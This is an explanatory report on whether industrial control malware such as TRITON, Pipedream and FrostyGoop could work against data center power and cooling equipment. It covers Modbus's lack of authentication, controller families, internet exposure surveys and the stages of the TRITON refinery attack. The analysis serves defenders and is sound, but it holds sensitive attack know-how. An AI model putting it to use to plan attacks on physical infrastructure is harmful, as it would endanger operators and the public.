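# Whether industrial control system attack toolkits transfer to data center facility equipment

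## What is an industrial attack toolkit, and what would it mean for one to transfer?

An industrial attack toolkit is reusable software built to interfere with the controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for the computers and networks that monitor or control such equipment, to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) of offices and servers. Malicious software made for OT is rare. Dragos, an OT security vendor, counted nine examples in its *FrostyGoop Intel Brief* (2024).

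Three of them matter most here. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) recounts that in August 2017 intruders used TRITON on the controllers that guard against accidents at a Saudi petrochemical refinery, and that those controllers shut the process down safely. Pipedream, which some analysts call Incontroller, is a set of tools that find, take over and control certain industrial devices, including Schneider Electric's. Four US agencies warned of it in April 2022 in *APT Cyber Tools Targeting ICS/SCADA Devices*, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). FrostyGoop is a Windows program that reads and writes values in controllers, according to *FrostyGoop* (2024), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' software and methods. Dragos connects it with a two-day loss of heating in Lviv, Ukraine.

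Although a data center is very different from a refinery or a heating company, it also depends on pumps, breakers and controllers, and some of the same manufacturers supply them. Whether a toolkit written for one place would work in the other depends a good deal on what "work" means, and knowing how a controller operates helps to define that.

### A pump and its controller

In a data center, a pump might push cold water through a hall of servers while a sensor on the return pipe measures how warm the water is when it comes back. The reading goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors, runs a stored program and operates equipment. The program compares the reading with a target chosen by the engineers, called the set point. If the set point is 24 degrees and the sensor reads 26, the program calculates a higher pump speed. The PLC sends that speed to the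 pump's motor, which is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. More water flows, the return temperature falls, and the next reading starts the cycle again. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the main US government reference on the subject, calls this arrangement a control loop. A cycle can take from milliseconds to minutes.

An operator follows the loop on a display, which shows the temperature, the pump speed and any alarms, and can change the set point from there. The loop can run without the display. Stouffer and colleagues note that small PLC installations generally have no central display and work with little human involvement.

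Control loops are also layered. The pump's set point may come from a building management system (BMS), the software and controllers that supervise a building's cooling, ventilation and related equipment. In that case, if someone changes the set point in the PLC, the BMS may restore the old value a moment later.

If the pump in the server hall fails, the servers get hot, but a similar failure at a chemical reactor may kill people. Plants with such risks therefore often add a safety controller, a separate controller used only to bring a process to a safe state when it passes set limits. While the PLC adjusts the reactor's pump, the safety controller monitors the temperature and, above a fixed limit, shuts off whatever feeds the reaction, regardless of what the PLC is doing.

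Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) describes safety controllers as a type of PLC built to a stricter standard, with redundant parts and outputs that can move to a safe position if the main processors fail. A fault in one therefore tends to stop the plant, which costs money but protects people. Engineers design each safety system around a study of the hazards at one site, so two plants with the same model of safety controller still have different safety systems. Stouffer and colleagues list chemical plants, refineries and nuclear processes as typical settings. They add that safety systems were once entirely separate from the ordinary control network, but some modern designs connect the two.

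### Programs and project files

Engineers write a PLC's program with engineering software, the maker's own tool for configuring and programming the controller. They save the result as a project file, which holds the controller's program and configuration for one installation. The file can also contain named variables and documentation, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Project File Infection* (2020). The engineering software loads the program into the PLC, which keeps running it after the engineer unplugs the laptop.

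The pump's project file would show which input carries the return temperature, what the set point is and when the alarm sounds. Anyone who holds the file has a partial description of the plant and something to load into the controller, so it deserves the same protection as a password. Some controllers also have a physical key that blocks changes to the program. Stouffer and colleagues advise owners to leave it in the "run" position except while an engineer is programming.

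### How Modbus works

The PLC exchanges readings and commands with other equipment, often over Modbus, a simple, widely used protocol for reading and writing numbered values in a device. Modicon, now part of Schneider Electric, introduced Modbus for process control. Buildings and energy systems now use it too, according to *Introduction to Modbus*, a primer from the standards body oneM2M.

Modbus works by request and reply. To read a value, the BMS sends the PLC a request with the value's number, and the PLC sends the value back. To change a value, the BMS sends its number and the new value, which the PLC stores and confirms. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006) sorts the values into four tables, for read-only bits, writable bits, read-only 16-bit numbers and writable 16-bit numbers. Each table has room for 65,536 items. The return temperature would normally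 be a read-only number and the set point a writable one.

The specification does not define what any of the numbers stand for, and it calls the link between a number and its function in the device "totally vendor device specific". Values also have no name or unit attached, so a stored 240 could be 24.0 degrees in one product, 240 volts in another and a delay of four minutes in a third. An engineer who wants to connect two devices needs the maker's list of values. On a programmable controller, the site's own engineers may have chosen the numbering, in which case no published list will help.

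The basic form of Modbus also has no authentication. As *Stealthy Deception Attacks Against SCADA Systems* (2017) explains, a device that uses it cannot tell an authorized sender of commands from an unauthorized one, and oneM2M points out that any machine on an Ethernet network can send a command. The Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* include a secure version that checks digital certificates at both ends and protects messages against tampering. But OT changes slowly. Stouffer and colleagues put the working life of OT equipment at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five for IT, and many devices have too little computing power for security features that their makers did not plan for.

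### What an attack has to include

Attacking a cooling plant requires more than the ability to send a Modbus message. The intruder needs access to the controller's network and software that can exchange messages in the controller's protocol. The software must also be able to alter the device by changing its stored values or its program. Finally, the intruder needs a payload fitted to the physical process, meaning the specific changes that will produce the intended effect.

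Toolkits mainly provide ways to communicate with devices and alter them. Attackers have to gain access by other means, and CISA describes Pipedream's tools as usable once attackers are already in the OT network. The agencies were worried that the expertise built into the tools lets less skilled operators do what used to require skilled ones.

A payload is much harder to package. When Dragos analyzed TRITON, it treated the software as a framework for delivering a new program to a safety controller, and the program itself as a separate item. Dragos judged that fitting the framework to a different controller's memory and writing a suitable program for it would take most of the effort, and that reuse could be extremely difficult even at another plant with the same controllers. Dragos had not received the files containing the replacement program, so this is an engineering judgment about what such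 a payload requires, not a finding about the one in Saudi Arabia. It helps explain a puzzle. *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (Green, Krotofil and Abbasi) starts from the observation that the exploitation of industrial control systems has been described as "both easy and impossible". It can be easy to get a controller to accept a message but much harder to make a plant do what an outsider planned.

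The usual way to describe this difference is the two-stage model in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015). It adapts a model that analysts at the defense company Lockheed Martin devised in 2011, which breaks an intrusion on an ordinary computer network into steps so that defenders can interrupt it at any of them. Stage 1 of the industrial version resembles an ordinary IT intrusion. Attackers research the target, get into a network, set up reliable communication with the machines they have compromised, and collect information. Much of the information they want is about engineering, and it often sits outside the plant, on a company's business network or with a supplier that keeps project files. Attackers can skip this stage if an operator has connected controllers directly to the internet.

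In Stage 2 the attackers use what they have learned to develop a capability for one installation. They test it on similar or identical equipment, which may mean buying the controllers, and then deliver it and carry out the attack. Defenders are unlikely to see the development work, because it normally takes place on the attackers' own systems with stolen data. Assante and Lee suggest that governments may be better placed to notice it, because they can watch for unusual purchases of industrial equipment.

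One of their two case studies is Havex, malware that gathered data from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years. Assante and Lee knew of no documented Stage 2 activity that followed. The other, Stuxnet, went through both stages. It reportedly destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, and investigators believe the attackers spent years collecting information about the site. Two cases are not much support for a general model, and this one includes no estimate of hours or cost. Dragos later applied it to TRITON, which it classed as a Stage 2 capability, but Lee founded Dragos, so that is hardly an independent test. The model is most useful for asking how much of the Stage 2 work is already built into a toolkit, and how much attackers would have to do again for the next site.

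### Three levels of transfer

"Transfer" can mean three things. Protocol transfer means the toolkit can exchange valid messages with the new equipment. Device transfer means it can change how the new controller behaves. Process transfer means it can produce an intended physical result at the new site.

In a hypothetical example, two buildings each have a cooling pump whose controller uses basic Modbus. Someone writes a small program that slows the first building's pump by sending a new number to value 7 in its controller. They then run the program in the second building, where the controller comes from another manufacturer. The controller accepts the message and returns a normal confirmation. This is protocol transfer, and it took no extra work. But the pump's speed doesn't change, because value 7 in this controller sets how long the display stays lit.

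Now suppose the person finds the right list of values, corrects the program and slows the second pump. That is device transfer, at least for this one function. The servers may still stay cool, perhaps because a standby pump starts when the flow drops, the BMS restores the old speed, or a technician sees an alarm and switches the pump to manual control. These responses don't appear in the messages between the program and the controller. The person would have to learn about them from drawings, the project file or people who know the building, and then design around them. This report uses "site-specific engineering" to mean the work of learning one installation and fitting an attack to it.

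Readers who confuse the levels of transfer can read official warnings too broadly. For example, CISA says that Pipedream's function for sending Modbus commands may also work on devices that Schneider Electric did not make. This concerns only protocol transfer, and is no reason to think that the commands would have a useful effect on those devices, let alone on the plant around them.

The difficulty of process transfer depends on what the attacker wants to achieve. Assante and Lee rate a simple denial of service, which disrupts the control system without steering it, as significantly easier than manipulating a process in a designed way. Dragos drew a similar distinction for safety systems, saying that stopping a plant takes some knowledge of it, while causing physical damage takes far more, probably more than an intruder could collect through computer networks alone. An attacker satisfied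 with any interruption at a data center needs less site-specific engineering than one who wants a particular hall to overheat at a particular time.

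## Which controllers run a data center's power and cooling?

A large data center has many controllers from many manufacturers, of roughly four kinds. PLCs run equipment that the site's own engineers or contractors want to program. Embedded controllers come inside machines such as chillers. The machine's maker writes the program, and the owner mostly adjusts settings. Protective relays are small computers that measure current and voltage and open a circuit breaker when they detect a fault. Building controllers, also called direct digital controls (DDC), operate fans, valves and pumps under the BMS.

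The boundaries between kinds of controller are loose. *Managing thermal loads in a colocation data center*, an article in the trade magazine Mission Critical, lists seven names for cooling controls, including BMS, DDC and PLC, and says they differ in function but serve a similar purpose. A chiller maker can also buy a PLC, program it and build it into the chiller, so the data center's owner sees it as an embedded controller. Even so, the kind of controller affects whether a toolkit transfers, because each kind tends to have its own protocols and engineering software.

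### From the utility connection to the racks

Electricity for a large site usually arrives at high or medium voltage, and transformers in a substation lower it. It then passes through switchgear, which consists of cabinets of circuit breakers that route power around the site and cut off any part with a fault. Protective relays control the breakers. A relay has to act within a fraction of a second, so it uses its own measurements and settings, and it keeps working if the central monitoring fails. Many relays send data over IEC 61850, a family of standards for automating substations, or DNP3, a protocol common at North American utilities. Some also use Modbus.

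An electrical power monitoring system (EPMS) collects readings from relays, breakers and meters and displays them to operators. Siemens' *Reference Architecture III* describes a redundant EPMS for high- and medium-voltage substations, as part of a package that covers both monitoring and control.

If the utility supply fails, a transfer switch moves the load to diesel generators. The generators take some seconds to start, so an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with power electronics, powers the servers in the meantime. All three machines normally have embedded controllers. The generator's controller, for example, starts the engine, keeps the speed and voltage steady, and stops the engine if the oil pressure drops. Where a site has many generators, a PLC may coordinate them. *An Invisible Attack Surface*, a 2026 survey by the security vendor TrendAI, describes PLCs and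 similar devices as common in power distribution, generator switchover and UPS management. It lists their usual protocols as Modbus, Siemens' S7 and EtherNet/IP, an industrial protocol that Rockwell Automation's PLCs use.

Some backup generators surely still have 1990s controls, given how long OT stays in service, but a campus built for AI in the past few years is unlikely to have them. Ferraz writes in *The cyber threat hiding in your generator room* that data centers installed most of today's backup systems in the late 1990s, and that the generators still use unencrypted protocols from that time. That date is hard to believe, because only 266 of the 1,063 US data centers in TrendAI's survey got their first permit before 2010, and 327 got theirs in 2021 or later. Ferraz also works for ABB, which sells the battery systems she recommends as a replacement.

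The maker of a UPS also writes its control program. Operators usually monitor the UPS through a network card that supports SNMP (the protocol IT staff use to monitor network equipment), Modbus or BACnet, the main protocol of building automation. TrendAI found two power units from Liebert, a brand of data center equipment, that responded over BACnet.

Distribution panels downstream of the UPS divide the power among rows of racks. In Schneider Electric's *Reference Design 65* (2018), meters along the electrical path check power quality and send their readings to the company's Power Monitoring Expert software. Equipment inside the rack also uses Modbus. The Open Compute Project, through which large operators share hardware designs, has a draft standard for this use, Keyhani and Sun's *Open Rack V3 Modbus Communication Specification* (2021).

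Much of the traffic on the electrical side is readings. A program that exchanges valid Modbus messages with a power meter can read how much power a room draws, but the meter usually doesn't control a breaker, so compatibility with the protocol alone would achieve little there. A campus that generates its own electricity also has power plant controls, which may include safety controllers.

### From the chips to the outside air

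Nearly all the electricity that reaches the chips turns into heat, and air used to be enough to carry it away. According to *What Does a Chiller Skid Have to Do With a $10 Billion* (2026), an article by the PLC maker Unitronics, engineers designed traditional air cooling for racks that draw 3 to 5 kilowatts, while racks in AI training clusters draw 30 to 120. Schneider Electric (2025) has published a design for racks of up to 142 kilowatts. At these densities, operators pump liquid through metal plates that sit on the chips.

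A coolant distribution unit (CDU) pumps the liquid around a closed loop. The CDU is a cabinet with pumps, valves and a heat exchanger, which transfers heat from the servers' coolant to the building's water without mixing the two. This separation keeps the coolant clean and lets the CDU hold its temperature above the dew point, so water doesn't condense on the electronics.

PLCs are common in data center power and cooling equipment. Motivair's 2024 brochure *Coolant Distribution Units* lists seven standard models, with capacities from 105 kilowatts to about 2.3 megawatts. All seven have PLC controls and offer Modbus and SNMP. Six also offer BACnet, and the other offers Redfish, a web-based protocol that IT staff use to manage servers and, increasingly, the equipment around them.

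According to Unitronics, the controller in a coolant distribution unit (CDU) reads temperature, pressure and leak sensors, sets the valves, and adjusts pump speeds, often by sending Modbus messages to the drives that power the pumps. It also reports to the building management system (BMS) over BACnet and to IT systems over Redfish or SNMP. CDUs can work in groups, so that if one stops, another takes up its load. Unitronics sells a module that lets the controllers in a group coordinate over CAN, a network also used in cars and machinery. Trane (2026) has a 1.35-megawatt CDU with a built-in transfer switch and a supercapacitor that powers the controller.

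The building's water then carries the heat to chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, or to outdoor coolers where the climate allows. A chiller normally comes with its maker's embedded controller. Daikin Applied's manual *MicroTech Chiller Controller* (2019), for example, covers the module that connects one such controller to a BACnet or Modbus network. Some chillers use both protocols. The Symbio 800 controller on some Trane chillers provides its data to the BMS over BACnet, and Trane's *Symbio 800 Integration Points List* (2024) shows that it can take its energy readings from a Schneider Electric meter over Modbus, in which case the BMS would have access only to the BACnet side.

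Air handlers remove the heat that still escapes into the room, and central control has become more important for them. *Data Center Controls Reliability* (Stein and Gill, 2018) reports that the most common design twenty years earlier used air conditioners that each ran independently. Newer designs save energy by coordinating many air handlers, fans, chillers and pumps. For example, one controller may calculate a fan speed from the air pressure in the hall and send it to every air handler.

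A central controller could become a single point of failure, and Stein and Gill insist that losing one controller must not mean losing cooling. Designers can install a second central controller or set up each air handler to keep running safely without one. Stein and Gill warn that redundant controllers add complexity and can make a system less reliable. Siemens, which sells redundant controls, says in *Redundant automation designs to increase uptime* that the control layer often lacks redundancy even where the machinery has it. An outsider therefore can't assume that a command to one controller will determine the hall's temperature.

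Unlike Modbus values, BACnet and Redfish values have names that reveal something about the equipment. Trane's list gives each BACnet value, such as a water temperature, a plain name and a unit. *Cooling Distribution Unit (CDU)*, a sample from DMTF, the standards body behind Redfish, gives the first pump's speed control a name, a set point of 45 and the unit "Percent". Such labels remove some of the guesswork for an engineer connecting new equipment, and would do the same for an intruder. They make device transfer easier but help little with process transfer.

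### PLCs or building controllers?

Each machine's manufacturer chooses its controller. The owner chooses between PLCs and building controllers for the plant-wide system that decides how many chillers and pumps run, and suppliers compete hard for that business.

Speed and price are the usual arguments in choosing between PLCs and building controllers. TechTarget's *Data center facility control systems* says a PLC's cycle takes milliseconds and a building controller's takes seconds. It estimates an installed cost of about $2,000 per connected sensor or actuator for industrial controls and $1,000 for commercial ones. The article is undated, so only the ratio is of much use. Mitsubishi Electric's *PLC instead of DDC for data center control* adds that many building controllers have commercial-grade parts that don't suit a critical site, but the company sells PLCs and so has an interest in making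 that case.

Some operators use PLCs for nearly everything. Rockwell Automation's *Data Centers* page describes a large cloud company's BMS that runs on redundant ControlLogix PLCs and covers water treatment, fuel, electrical distribution and cooling. The BMS also connects to the site's existing conventional building automation system. Siemens' *Reference Architecture II* likewise uses redundant PLCs for both building management and power monitoring. By contrast, Trane (2026) describes a chiller plant manager that relies on the controls inside each machine and needs no additional controllers.

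Liquid cooling has given PLC makers another market. Unitronics' *Data Center Cooling & Energy Automation* presents the company's UniStream PLC as one device for controlling CDUs, chillers, air handlers, power distribution, UPS systems and generators, with a built-in display and support for more than ten protocols. Unitronics also supplies control packages for CDUs of 250 kilowatts to 2 megawatts. The use of its PLCs in data centers matters because intruders have already gained access to Unitronics PLCs at other kinds of sites.

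In *Redfish-Embedded PLCs Revolutionize Data Center Cooling* (2025), Unitronics called UniStream the only PLC on the market with Redfish built in. It wrote that other makers' PLCs need a gateway, a separate device that translates between protocols. If more PLCs gain such features, the same controller will sit on both the machinery's network and the IT staff's network, and owners will have to decide how far to separate the two.

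Google's Project Deschutes could spread a common design more widely. *Project Deschutes* (Kabbani, 2025) describes a 2-megawatt CDU whose specification Google has released through the Open Compute Project so that any company can build it. Eight manufacturers had shown prototypes by November 2025. Unitronics reports that the specification lists it as the recommended supplier of software and controls. The listing suggests serious interest from a large buyer, but it doesn't establish how many of the eight manufacturers use a Unitronics PLC or how many units are running.

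Manufacturers across the market publish what a product is for and sometimes describe a customer, but they rarely publish how many of their controllers are installed in data centers. Their material includes no market shares for PLCs, building controllers or embedded controllers, so claims that a given controller is "standard" in AI data centers are extrapolated from brochures.

### Schneider Electric's product families

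Schneider Electric's name appears in official warnings about industrial malware and in brochures for AI data centers. It would be easy to conclude that the same equipment is involved, but the company sells many unrelated controllers. The main families are these:

| Family | What it is | Likely place in a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Triconex | Safety controllers for hazardous industrial processes | Possibly an on-site power plant |
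| Modicon M340 and M580 | Larger PLCs for process automation | Possibly a central cooling or electrical plant |
| Modicon M221, M241, M251 and M262 | Smaller PLCs, mostly for machines | Possibly inside pumping or cooling machinery |
| Modicon M171, M172 and M173 | PLCs for heating, cooling and pumping machinery | Chillers, precision air conditioners, pumps |
| SpaceLogic | Building controllers and related devices | Under the BMS |
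| Galaxy | UPS systems | Between the switchgear and the racks |
| PowerLogic | Power meters | Along the electrical path |
| Motivair | CDUs and other liquid cooling equipment | In or near the rows of racks |

Knowing that a data center uses a Modicon controller isn't enough to judge whether an attack toolkit would work on it, because Schneider Electric sells several kinds of controller under that name. Its *Modicon* page lists controllers for heating and cooling separately from general PLCs, motion controllers and the larger M340 and M580. Pipedream's Schneider-specific functions apply to certain Modicon PLCs. TRITON targeted Triconex controllers, which use different hardware and engineering software from those PLCs. Triconex is also separate from the Modicon safety controllers, which are sold under the Preventa name and protect people around machinery.

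The M171, M172 and M173 have the clearest connection with cooling. Schneider Electric offers them to companies that build chillers, air handlers, pumps and precision air conditioners, the type that cools server rooms (*Logic controllers for HVAC and Pumping applications*, 2024). The M171 Optimized and M173 Optimized use Modbus over a serial cable, while the M172 can also use BACnet, LonWorks (an older building protocol) and Modbus over Ethernet. Machine builders program all three lines with EcoStruxure Machine Expert - HVAC, which includes a library of ready-made functions. They decide what the program does, so two chillers with the same M172 may behave differently.

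The brand on a machine doesn't reliably identify who made the controller inside. Motivair now belongs to Schneider Electric, but its brochure says its coolant distribution units (CDUs) have "a powerful PLC" without naming the PLC's maker. Schneider Electric also supplies controls for other companies' cooling machines. Its *For OEMs choosing data center HVAC infrastructure partners, size matters* (2026) reports that one such partner won a contract for 2,000 units from a hyperscaler, a company that operates very large data centers. An inventory that recorded only the name on the cabinet would miss controls like these.

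EcoStruxure is an even vaguer name, which Schneider Electric applies to programming tools, power monitoring software, building management and a data center platform that ties them together. Schneider Electric's *AI Infrastructure and Liquid-cooled Controls Design* (2025) covers the cooling plant, CDUs, distribution panels and the electrical system from high voltage down to the racks. It also connects the BMS and EPMS to NVIDIA's software for running AI clusters, using MQTT, a protocol for publishing data to many recipients. The company's *How reference designs help HVAC OEMs reduce cost and risk* (2026) promotes its designs to makers of cooling machinery partly on the grounds that they come with equipment lists and schematics. Such designs standardize a good deal between sites, but a buyer can still choose other products for many of the parts.

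### Evidence from the public internet

TrendAI's survey is one of the few attempts to count control equipment around data centers. The researchers took the locations of 1,063 US data centers from a *Business Insider* investigation. They then searched Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, for industrial and building protocols within one kilometer of each. The search returned 73,847 records. After removing duplicates, decoys and ordinary web servers, TrendAI kept 6,300 findings that it considers reliable:

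| Protocol | Findings | Share | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACnet | 3,664 | 58% | Cooling, ventilation, lighting, access control |
| Niagara/Fox | 1,453 | 23% | Platforms that join a building's systems |
| EtherNet/IP | 402 | 6% | Industrial PLCs |
| Protocols on port 102 | 259 | 4% | Almost all IEC 61850 power equipment |
| Modbus | 159 | 3% | Power meters, industrial devices |
| OPC UA and DNP3 | 14 | under 1% | Industrial data exchange, utilities |
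| Found by maker's name | 349 | 6% | Mostly building equipment |

Niagara is a software platform from Tridium, a Honeywell company, that brings equipment from different makers into one system. Its protocol is called Fox. A port is a numbered channel on a networked device, and several protocols use port 102. TrendAI describes its 6,300 findings as devices, but they come from a list that pairs devices with ports and cover only 3,991 internet addresses, so some machines are probably counted more than once.

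A bigger problem is that an internet address doesn't show where a device is. Shodan estimates the location from internet providers' records, and providers often register a whole block of addresses at a regional office or city center. As a result, the 6,300 findings fall on 82 points, one of which has 925 of them. Fifteen clusters, all near city centers, hold 92 percent. A finding "near" a data center may therefore come from an office, school or hospital several miles away that uses the same provider.

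TrendAI acknowledges this and argues that it strengthens the main finding, since the devices exist in the same markets as data centers, but so does almost any building equipment in an American city. Only 100 of the 1,063 data centers had any finding nearby, and that may reflect where providers register addresses more than it reflects the data centers. The same doubt applies to TrendAI's comparison by age, in which 13.1 percent of sites permitted since 2021 had exposed devices nearby, compared with 4.9 percent of those from before 2010. TrendAI suggests hurried construction as one possible reason, but new sites may be closer to the registered locations.

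TrendAI attributes 28 findings to Schneider Electric and 16 to Vertiv and its Liebert brand. It considers the Vertiv and Liebert equipment a strong sign that data centers' own systems are exposed. Some may be, but equipment from these brands also powers and cools small server rooms in ordinary buildings.

The survey is also limited as an estimate of how common Modbus is, because Shodan can list only devices that answer from the public internet. It misses controllers behind a firewall that blocks outside requests, and those on a private network with no route to the internet. It also misses devices that use Modbus over a serial cable, because they have no internet address on that cable. Even when someone exposes a machine by mistake, an outside scan may show only its BACnet side. The Trane chiller with a Modbus energy meter would count as one BACnet device.

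Modbus often connects a controller to the drives, meters and pumps beneath it, so an internet survey will tend to undercount it. The survey's shares, 3 percent for Modbus and 58 percent for BACnet, are not estimates of how much data center equipment uses each protocol. Still, both the survey and the makers' documents indicate that BACnet is common where cooling equipment connects to the building's wider network. The documents also show Modbus in CDUs, chillers, power meters and racks, where internet scans would miss most of it.

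## Does TRITON's target exist in data centers?

TRITON works only against an older type of Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controller. An ordinary data hall is unlikely to contain one, but a campus that generates its own electricity from gas might. Even there, attackers would have to repeat much of the work behind the original attack.

### The attack on the refinery

The Triconex controllers at the Saudi refinery protected units that included sulfur recovery and burner management. Sulfur recovery units process hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas that refiners remove from fuel. A burner management system lets fuel into a furnace only when it can burn safely, because unburned gas can collect and explode. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* (2022), a malfunction in these systems could have caused explosions and released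 toxic gas.

The intruders began on the company's office network. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which draws on public reports, dates their entry to May 2017 at the latest and attributes it to a poorly configured firewall. By the end of that month they had stolen administrator passwords and reached an engineering workstation connected to the Triconex controllers. E&E News reported in 2019 that investigators believed the intruders had also breached the ordinary control system. They might therefore have been able to push the process toward a dangerous state while the safety controllers failed to respond.

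Staff had left the physical key in the "program" position on some of the safety controllers. The intruders chose one of these controllers and installed an early version of TRITON on it on June 2. The controller detected a fault within minutes and shut the refinery down for a week. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. They attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure, and the intruders kept their access for another two months.

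The attackers came back with a version customized for the refinery's model of controller. On the evening of August 4, the safety system shut the plant down again. This time engineers looked further and noticed unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, which led investigators to the malware. Schneider Electric's technicians at first mistook it for everyday plant software, according to CyberScoop's *Trisis has the security world spooked, stumped and searching for answers*.

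Accounts of the August shutdown differ. Idaho National Laboratory says six controllers stopped the whole refinery for ten days. E&E News says two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline, and that at least six controllers were infected. The laboratory's estimate of $938,000 in lost revenue is hard to believe for a ten-day shutdown, because the company sold more than $9 billion of products a year, or about $1 million an hour.

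### What the malware changed

One part of TRITON ran on a Windows computer and installed a second, hidden part in a safety controller. According to CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), which calls the malware HatMan, the intruders could then read and change the controller's memory and run their own code on it.

CISA later analyzed the two files that Dragos lacked in 2017 and found that one was an installer and the other was the remote-access program. Neither contained new safety rules for the refinery. CISA thought it very likely that the attackers had also developed something to act on the ordinary control system, but that component had not come to light by 2019.

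The known code can therefore achieve device transfer on a matching controller, but it contains no instructions for attacking a particular process. An attacker could use it to study a controller from the inside, but would then have to work out what to change.

The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) that the conspirators designed TRITON to stop the refinery's safety systems from functioning while everything appeared normal. Disabling a safety system doesn't cause an accident by itself. Something else has to go wrong, by chance or because the attackers arrange it, and any remaining protection, such as a pressure relief valve, has to fail too.

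The plant shut down safely because a Triconex controller has three main processors that run the same program and vote on the result in every cycle. If one processor's result differs from the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service. In August, according to Idaho National Laboratory, the program code failed a validation check between the redundant processors, and the controllers moved the process to a safe state. In CISA's own tests, at least one main processor faulted when the malware repeatedly tried to load its program. That may explain the shutdowns at the refinery, though a laboratory result can't confirm it.

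The bugs in TRITON were fixable. In *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), the first US government report on the malware, ICS-CERT warned that the attackers might already have corrected them. CISA later tested a copy with the known bugs corrected and confirmed that it could run arbitrary code on a Triconex controller.

### What had to match

TRITON required equipment that closely matched the refinery's. CISA found that it worked on one model of main processor running firmware (the device's built-in software) versions 10.0 to 10.4. The unmodified malware did not work on earlier or later versions, although CISA could not rule out that a modified copy would. Newer Triconex controllers use a different type of processor and would require a different version of the malware. Dragos concluded in 2017 that TRITON exploited no vulnerability, but CISA later identified one in the affected firmware.

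The malware also depended on the protocol that TriStation, the Triconex engineering software, uses to communicate with the controllers. Schneider Electric had not published this protocol, so the developers had to write their own version. The protocol required no authentication, which made it easy to misuse once they understood it. But it is specific to Triconex. A program that sends Modbus messages can at least get a reply from equipment made by dozens of manufacturers, whereas TRITON cannot communicate with a chiller, a protective relay or another company's safety controller.

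According to E&E News, the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left with the key in program mode. CISA found that the malware, once installed, obeyed commands in any key position, including "run". An owner who found a controller in program mode and turned the key back would therefore not have removed an intruder who was already there.

Alarms on the refinery operators' screens indicated that controllers were in program mode. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the operators dismissed the alarms because the plant's procedures required them only to acknowledge such alarms once a day.

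### The work behind TRITON

CISA judged from the code that the developers knew Triconex controllers well and had refined the malware over a long time. It suggested they could have worked out the TriStation protocol from recorded traffic, other manufacturers' documentation and a similar Triconex protocol that Schneider Electric does document. FireEye, the security company that investigated the attack, reported in 2018 that the developers had probably also reverse engineered legitimate Schneider Electric software files.

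The attackers probably also had a controller to practice on. Dragos assumed that they tested the malware in-house before using it, and a realistic test would have required the same Triconex hardware. If they did test it, they missed a lot, since both attempts at the refinery ended in a shutdown they apparently didn't want.

The campaign at the refinery lasted about four months, not counting the time spent writing the malware. Jeffries and colleagues report that the intruders had been on the corporate network for at least a year before they reached the safety system, but that figure probably comes from a different site. CERT-EU (2019), the computer security team of the European Union's institutions, relays a FireEye report that the same group spent almost a year in a second facility's network before gaining access to the safety workstation. If so, the group still needed a long time at the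 next plant after having attacked the first.

In 2018, Andrew Kling, a Schneider Electric director, said the attackers had "unlimited resources". Schneider made the compromised equipment and has an obvious interest in portraying them as formidable, but the months of work and the custom code point to a well-funded team.

TRITON also did not spread on its own. According to the technical analyses, the attackers ran the program separately against each controller, although Dark Reading writes that the second version "copied itself" to other Triconex controllers within hours. A tool that must be run separately against each controller can't move through a campus unattended in search of suitable equipment.

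The choice of Triconex is weak evidence of which equipment attackers would choose elsewhere. Dragos argued that the developers wrote malware for Triconex because their intended victim used it, and that they would have targeted another manufacturer's product if the refinery had installed one. By the same reasoning, a team with months to prepare an attack on a data center would start from the controllers installed at that site.

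### The group's later activity and Schneider Electric's fixes

In June 2021 a US grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian Ministry of Defense research institute, over the attack. The Department of Justice unsealed the indictment in March 2022. Prosecutors also allege that between February and July 2018 he and others researched similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to break into the computers of the company that owned them. No court has ruled on these allegations.

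Other reports suggest that the group was interested in more than refineries. Dragos reported in 2019 that the group had been scouting electric utilities in the United States and the Asia-Pacific region, with no known successful intrusion. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), written with the FBI and the Department of Energy, says that people associated with the institute tried to reach the OT systems of a US-based company. The agencies had no information that these people had intentionally disrupted any US energy infrastructure. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) warned that the group was still targeting the global energy sector.

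TRITON itself seems to have been used only once. MITRE ATT&CK's *Triton* (2019), last modified in April 2026, lists one campaign that used it, the 2017 attack. A public catalog can't include undisclosed attacks, but nine years without a second known use fits the view that the code is hard to reuse.

Schneider Electric released a patch for the vulnerable firmware and set up a service to check controllers for the malware. Customers send in data from each controller and receive a report on whether it is infected and how to clean it. ICS-CERT's *ICS Advisory (ICSA-18-107-02)* notes that the service required a support contract from February 2019. Owners without one, perhaps including those with the oldest equipment, would have had less help.

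Newer Triconex controllers also use digital certificates to check who is programming them. CISA doubted that this would stop a capable attacker, because an intruder who controls the engineering workstation could use the certificates stored on it. In an alert, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised owners to display an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode, and to remove the key and store it securely.

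### Safety controllers in data halls

Data centers have hazards such as batteries, diesel fuel and high-voltage equipment. Designers usually manage these with protective relays, fire detection panels and automatic shutoffs inside each machine. None of these protections requires the kind of safety controller used on a refinery furnace, and an ordinary cooling loop rarely endangers people enough to justify one.

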